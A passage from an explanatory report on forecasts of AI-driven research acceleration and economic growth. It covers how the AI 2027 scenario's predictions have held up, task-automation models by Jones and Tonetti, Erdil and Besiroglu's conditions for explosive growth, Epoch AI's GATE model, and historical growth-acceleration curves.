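The 26% figure is hard to reconcile with the estimated acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from METR's assessment, that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. With middle values in Kwa's model, AI would have to multiply research labour twelvefold to produce that speedup, which means doing about 92% of the tasks. Even with the values in his range that make labour most useful, AI would have to do 78%. AI may also help a great deal with work that people still lead, extra labour may be worth more than Kwa assumes, or the 1.7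 estimate may be too high.

### How the forecasts have held up

The AI Futures Project has checked its scenario, *AI 2027*, against events, which few forecasters in this field have done. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario placed takeoff between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, takeoff would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at 70% to 90%.

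An average like this can hide large misses. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. They also attributed part of the shortfall to having lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

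The November assessment reversed that. If METR is right, AI's acceleration of research is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive one, put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

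Their simpler methods mostly agree. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives the second half of 2027, extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. When they keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date is February 2027. But these methods aren't independent, since several use data from Anthropic, and METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change.

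A forecast is fragile if one partly redacted assessment can move it this far in three months. The miss in August is also a reason to doubt both ends of the model's stated ranges. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that too few predictions have resolved to judge how well calibrated forecasters are. It recommends that independent institutions test takeoff models as thoroughly as they test climate and macroeconomic models.

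### Ability inside AI companies

All these models mainly forecast what AI will be able to do, and the recent ones concentrate on research inside a leading AI company. Diffusion is unusually easy there because the company already has the AI, its staff know how to use it, and no customer or regulator has to approve each new use. Davidson therefore expected AI's impact on AI research to lag only slightly behind its capabilities. He expected capability takeoff to last about three years, but thought firms in the wider economy would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of cognitive tasks to using it for more than 95%. He based the ten-year estimate on ordinary adoption delays, resistance from workers and organisations, and caution about handing over decisions. The estimate assumes that developers can make the AI reliably pursue the goals they intend.

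The AI Futures Model includes top-expert-dominating AI, which could in principle do any office job, but not firms' decisions about whether to use it. Kwa's model also leaves out the wider economy, unlike Epoch AI's GATE model, which links AI progress to investment and output.

A fast takeoff inside a company could temporarily delay AI's spread. Davidson pointed out that a company able to automate its own research might prefer to use its chips for that instead of serving customers. Once further research brought smaller gains, the company would have a strong reason to sell its AI, and it could suddenly offer superhuman AI to firms that had seen little change during the takeoff.

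## From capable AI to economic growth

Even if every firm started using a superhuman AI on the same day, output might grow much less than the AI's abilities would suggest. An AI could design a house in seconds, but bricklayers would still take months to build it. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers can solve equations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which ones to solve.

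### Making part of the economy free

Suppose AI makes some tasks so cheap that their output is effectively unlimited, and nothing else changes. The effect on total output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks across the whole economy. The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 1/2. Total output, Y, then satisfies

1 ÷ Y = a ÷ A + b ÷ B

A is the output of the tasks that AI takes over, B is the output of all the others, and a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive market, a ÷ A makes up the same fraction of the right-hand side as the AI tasks make up of total spending. Call that fraction s. When A becomes unlimited, a ÷ A shrinks to zero and only b ÷ B remains, which equals (1 − s) ÷ Y. So

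new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

Software makes up about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. If AI made half the economy free, output would double. At 95%, output would rise 20-fold, and at 99%, it would rise 100-fold. Going from 95% to 99% thus multiplies output by five, a larger gain than the doubling from the first 50%. The gain grows without limit as the free share of the economy approaches 100%.

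*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that for other values of σ, output rises by a factor of [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ)). The table gives this factor.

| Share of the economy made free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

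Economists haven't settled the value of σ. Estimates of how easily machines as a whole can replace workers mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.9. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They treat such estimates as upper limits on σ because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks. Spending on computers supports a value below 1. Computing has become much cheaper since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have bought enough more of it to raise that share.

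Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at a third of the economy and calculate that, with σ at 0.3, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by a little under a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%. The formula gives the same result with σ at 0.2.

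These calculations assume that the people whose work AI takes over don't move to other tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, let workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, as Tadepalli does with researchers. If σ is 1/2, the limit then becomes 1 ÷ (1 − s)², so automating half of all tasks would quadruple output, and automating 90% would raise it 100-fold instead of 10-fold. An economy would take years to get near this limit because workers need time to retrain, as an accountant would to become an electrician. AI would also have to supply practically unlimited work on every task it took over. If it did only nine times as much work as people had done, even complete automation would raise output no more than about tenfold.

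How much the gain raised annual growth would depend on how long it took. A doubling spread over twenty years adds about 3.5% a year. A 20-fold increase adds 16% a year over twenty years, or 35% a year over ten.

### The pace of past automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how quickly American firms have automated tasks since 1950. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and to estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

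Machines also improved at their tasks faster than people did at theirs, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity since then. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

The model implies a useful rule of thumb. If people hardly improve at individual tasks and investment in machines keeps pace, output per worker grows each year by roughly

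x ÷ (1 − σ)

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate that year. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, growth is 2.4%, close to America's long-run rate. For growth of 14%, firms would have to automate 10% of the remaining tasks every year. Only tasks that firms have actually handed to machines count towards x, so slow diffusion would hold growth down however capable AI became.

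To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation helps people find new ideas, and those ideas improve machines and lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, average income is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. In an earlier draft, this gain was 19%, and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change again.

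Long-run growth depends on whether some tasks always need people. In the simulations, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year if people permanently keep 3% of tasks, but explodes if machines take over every task. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so decades of steady growth would not show which one the economy was on.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a much faster case, which they regard as extreme. It assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. In this simulation, growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the long-run rate, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

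Their account of the past relies heavily on a chatbot's estimates, which they call a "heroic measurement". If firms automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Critics mostly object to using past automation as a guide to AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at every job that matters for growth. It expects the remaining weak links to be constraints such as energy, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect that for several decades people will keep some jobs, such as caring for a confused dementia patient overnight or rewiring an old building. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show whether AI will break the trend.

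*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) goes further and argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen.

Weak links can delay explosive growth without preventing it. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1/2, displaced workers move to other tasks, and firms automate another 1% of all tasks each year. Growth is about 2% in the first year, 4% when people still do half the tasks, 11% when they do a fifth, and 56% when they do a twentieth. Erdil and Besiroglu find the same pattern, and the harder it is to substitute one task for another, the more of the growth comes at the end.

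Past automation didn't proceed at such a constant pace. Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms automated 22% of all tasks between 1950 and 1975 but only 9% between 2000 and 2023. If AI follows that pattern, automating the last tasks will take a very long time. But if a general AI can learn the last tasks as easily as the earlier ones, growth could accelerate sharply after years of little apparent change.

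The harms from AI could come sooner than the benefits. Jones points out that because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to one link can be very costly. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system could disrupt the whole economy long before AI had automated enough tasks to speed up growth.

### Workers that investment can buy

In most economic models, explosive growth becomes possible when AI can replace nearly all human labour. Ordinarily, firms can invest in more machines but not in more people. As each worker gets more machines, an extra machine adds less output, so investment alone can't sustain fast growth. If AI systems, with robots where necessary, can do people's jobs, firms can invest in more workers too. Doubling both the machines and the AI workers doubles output, which then pays for more of both.

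Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% in a year. They calculate what that would take even if technology stopped improving. We can rewrite their result as

growth rate ≈ 30% × v × (150,000 ÷ c)^0.7

where v is the share of output that the economy invests and c is the cost, in dollars, of an AI that does one person's work. From chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, they put c at about $15,000. An economy that invested 20% of its output would then grow by about 30% a year.

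That cost leaves out robots. The table adds a robot at $30,000, the figure Binder uses in his work on an industrial explosion, and then one at $100,000, roughly the price Erdil and Besiroglu cite for an advanced industrial robot.

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth if the economy invests 20% | Growth if it invests 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 (computing only) | 30% | 60% |
| $45,000 (with a $30,000 robot) | 14% | 28% |
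| $115,000 (with a $100,000 robot) | 7% | 14% |

The bottom two rows are pessimistic, because AI office workers wouldn't need robots and robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them. But the table ignores wear, which matters a great deal for chips. If equipment lost about 30% of its value each year, Erdil and Besiroglu find that the economy would have to invest around 40% of its output to keep growth explosive, a rate that some East Asian countries have reached. The estimate of the computation needed to match a brain could also be too low. If it took ten times as much, the computing alone would cost $150,000 at the same chip prices, and growth would be only 6% at the lower rate of investment.

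New ideas would speed growth up further, since a larger AI workforce could do more research. Using an estimate of how quickly ideas have become harder to find across the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output at least 1.6-fold. In principle, doubling every input should double output, so growth could accelerate even if shortages of land or energy took away part of the gain.

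Such shortages would eventually stop the acceleration, but perhaps not soon. Cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land, and sunlight could supply far more energy than people now use. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that these resources would allow output to grow about 100-fold even if they were used no more efficiently than today. They also doubt that regulation would hold growth down for decades. England once banned exports of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers carried machines and blueprints abroad, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

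Erdil and Besiroglu think each main objection is unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself, but they give only about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They note that several of the objections depend on σ, so if one is right, others probably are too. They also warn that predictions of explosive growth apply economic models to conditions nobody has observed.

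### How quickly an economy can invest

An economy can't grow by 30% a year for long unless its stock of factories, power stations and other equipment grows about as fast. During its catch-up, China's economy grew around 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help an economy build twice as fast as that. In their model, delays of a few years between paying for new equipment and having it reduce growth only slightly.

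Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes these frictions in a simulation that anyone can run online with their own assumptions. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do and how many AI workers are available for them. Automation then raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

*GATE* also includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. Suppose that expanding the stock of machines and AI workers by some percentage in a year raises their price by half that percentage. An economy that would otherwise have grown by 30% grows by about 26%, because the budget that would have bought 30% more machines and AI workers buys only 26% more at a 13% higher price. An economy that would have grown by 150% grows by 100%. Adjustment costs in this example slow extreme growth much more than moderate growth.

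Other assumptions in *GATE* favour fast growth. A single planner chooses how much to invest for everyone's long-run benefit and, in the basic version, knows in advance what AI will be able to do, whereas real AI companies don't know when customers will arrive. Users can include uncertainty in the model, which may reduce investment and slow automation. The model's adjustment costs apply to chips and other capital, but much of the complementary investment that delayed the gains from electricity went into new layouts and procedures.

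*GATE* also offers two extreme assumptions about displaced workers: either they all move smoothly to tasks that AI can't yet do, or they all leave work permanently. With σ at 1/2 and half of all tasks automated, output quadruples under the first assumption and doubles under the second. The model leaves out some sources of growth, including all technological progress unrelated to AI.

### Which history is the right comparison?

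American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and none changed the long-run rate. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without them. On that view, AI could likewise transform many kinds of work while helping to keep growth at 2%.

Over thousands of years, though, growth has sped up enormously. Robin Hanson expects AI to spread slowly because steam and electricity did, but he also wrote one of the best-known arguments that growth can change abruptly. His 2000 paper divided economic history into hunting, farming and industrial periods, each with roughly steady growth. World output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting period and every 900 years in the farming period. He estimated that the industrial period was heading towards a doubling every six years, which is faster than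 the world economy has yet grown.

In Hanson's estimates, farming grew almost 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson said the pattern only "weakly" suggested such a change, which is fair for a pattern based on only two transitions.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted one continuous curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his equation, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

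growth rate of Y = k × Y^B

Y is world output and k is a constant. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, which means that each time output doubled, the growth rate rose by about 46%. When he allowed for random shocks, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047. He took this as a sign that growth could be unstable, not as a literal forecast.

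Early figures for world output are a weak basis for a curve of long-run growth. Nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, so researchers usually multiply a rough estimate of population by an assumed income close to subsistence. Many of the data points are therefore partly guesses, and a curve fitted to them can look more precise than it is.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, also objected in 2020 that the evidence of acceleration comes largely from the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution. If both were one-off changes with their own causes, a smoothly accelerating curve could fit the numbers fairly well without describing what drove growth. The data for the thousands of years between them are too poor to show whether growth was steadily accelerating.

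Recent growth also doesn't fit the curve. World output has grown more slowly since about 1970 than in the decades before, although the economy is much larger. An earlier forecast of the same kind failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Birth rates fell, and the population on that date was a little over eight billion.

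Those falling birth rates may explain why growth stopped accelerating after doing so for so long. In the theory that Erdil and Besiroglu favour, more output once allowed more people to survive, more people found more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. As countries grew rich, families had fewer children, and extra output no longer produced extra people. Electricity and computers raised output without restoring that loop. AI workers would restore it, because an economy could use its extra output to make more of them.

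If this theory is right, AI will resemble electricity as long as people still do essential work, but once it can replace them, its effects will be more like those of population growth. The theory doesn't depend on precise figures for ancient output. But some economists think institutions such as property rights matter more for growth than the number of people looking for ideas. If they are right, adding billions of AI workers might do less than past population growth suggests.

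### Growth forecasts

Published forecasts differ widely. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his data choices, calculated 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1% higher on Acemoglu's figure and about 7% higher on Aghion and Bunel's. The first three rows of the table cover economies that use AI but in which people still do much of the work.

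| Source | Forecast or simulation |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI adds less than 0.1 points a year to productivity growth for a decade |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | AI adds 0.7 points a year to productivity growth for a decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, if past automation continues | American growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones, if all machines improve as fast as computers | American growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 |
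| Bayesian Investor | Growth reaches at least 30% a year by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About an even chance of world growth above 30% in some year this century |

The 13% comes from a May 2026 presentation by Jones; the figure in the March paper was almost 10%. Small changes in his assumptions evidently have large effects when growth leads to further growth.

In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, machine learning researchers estimated the chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty.
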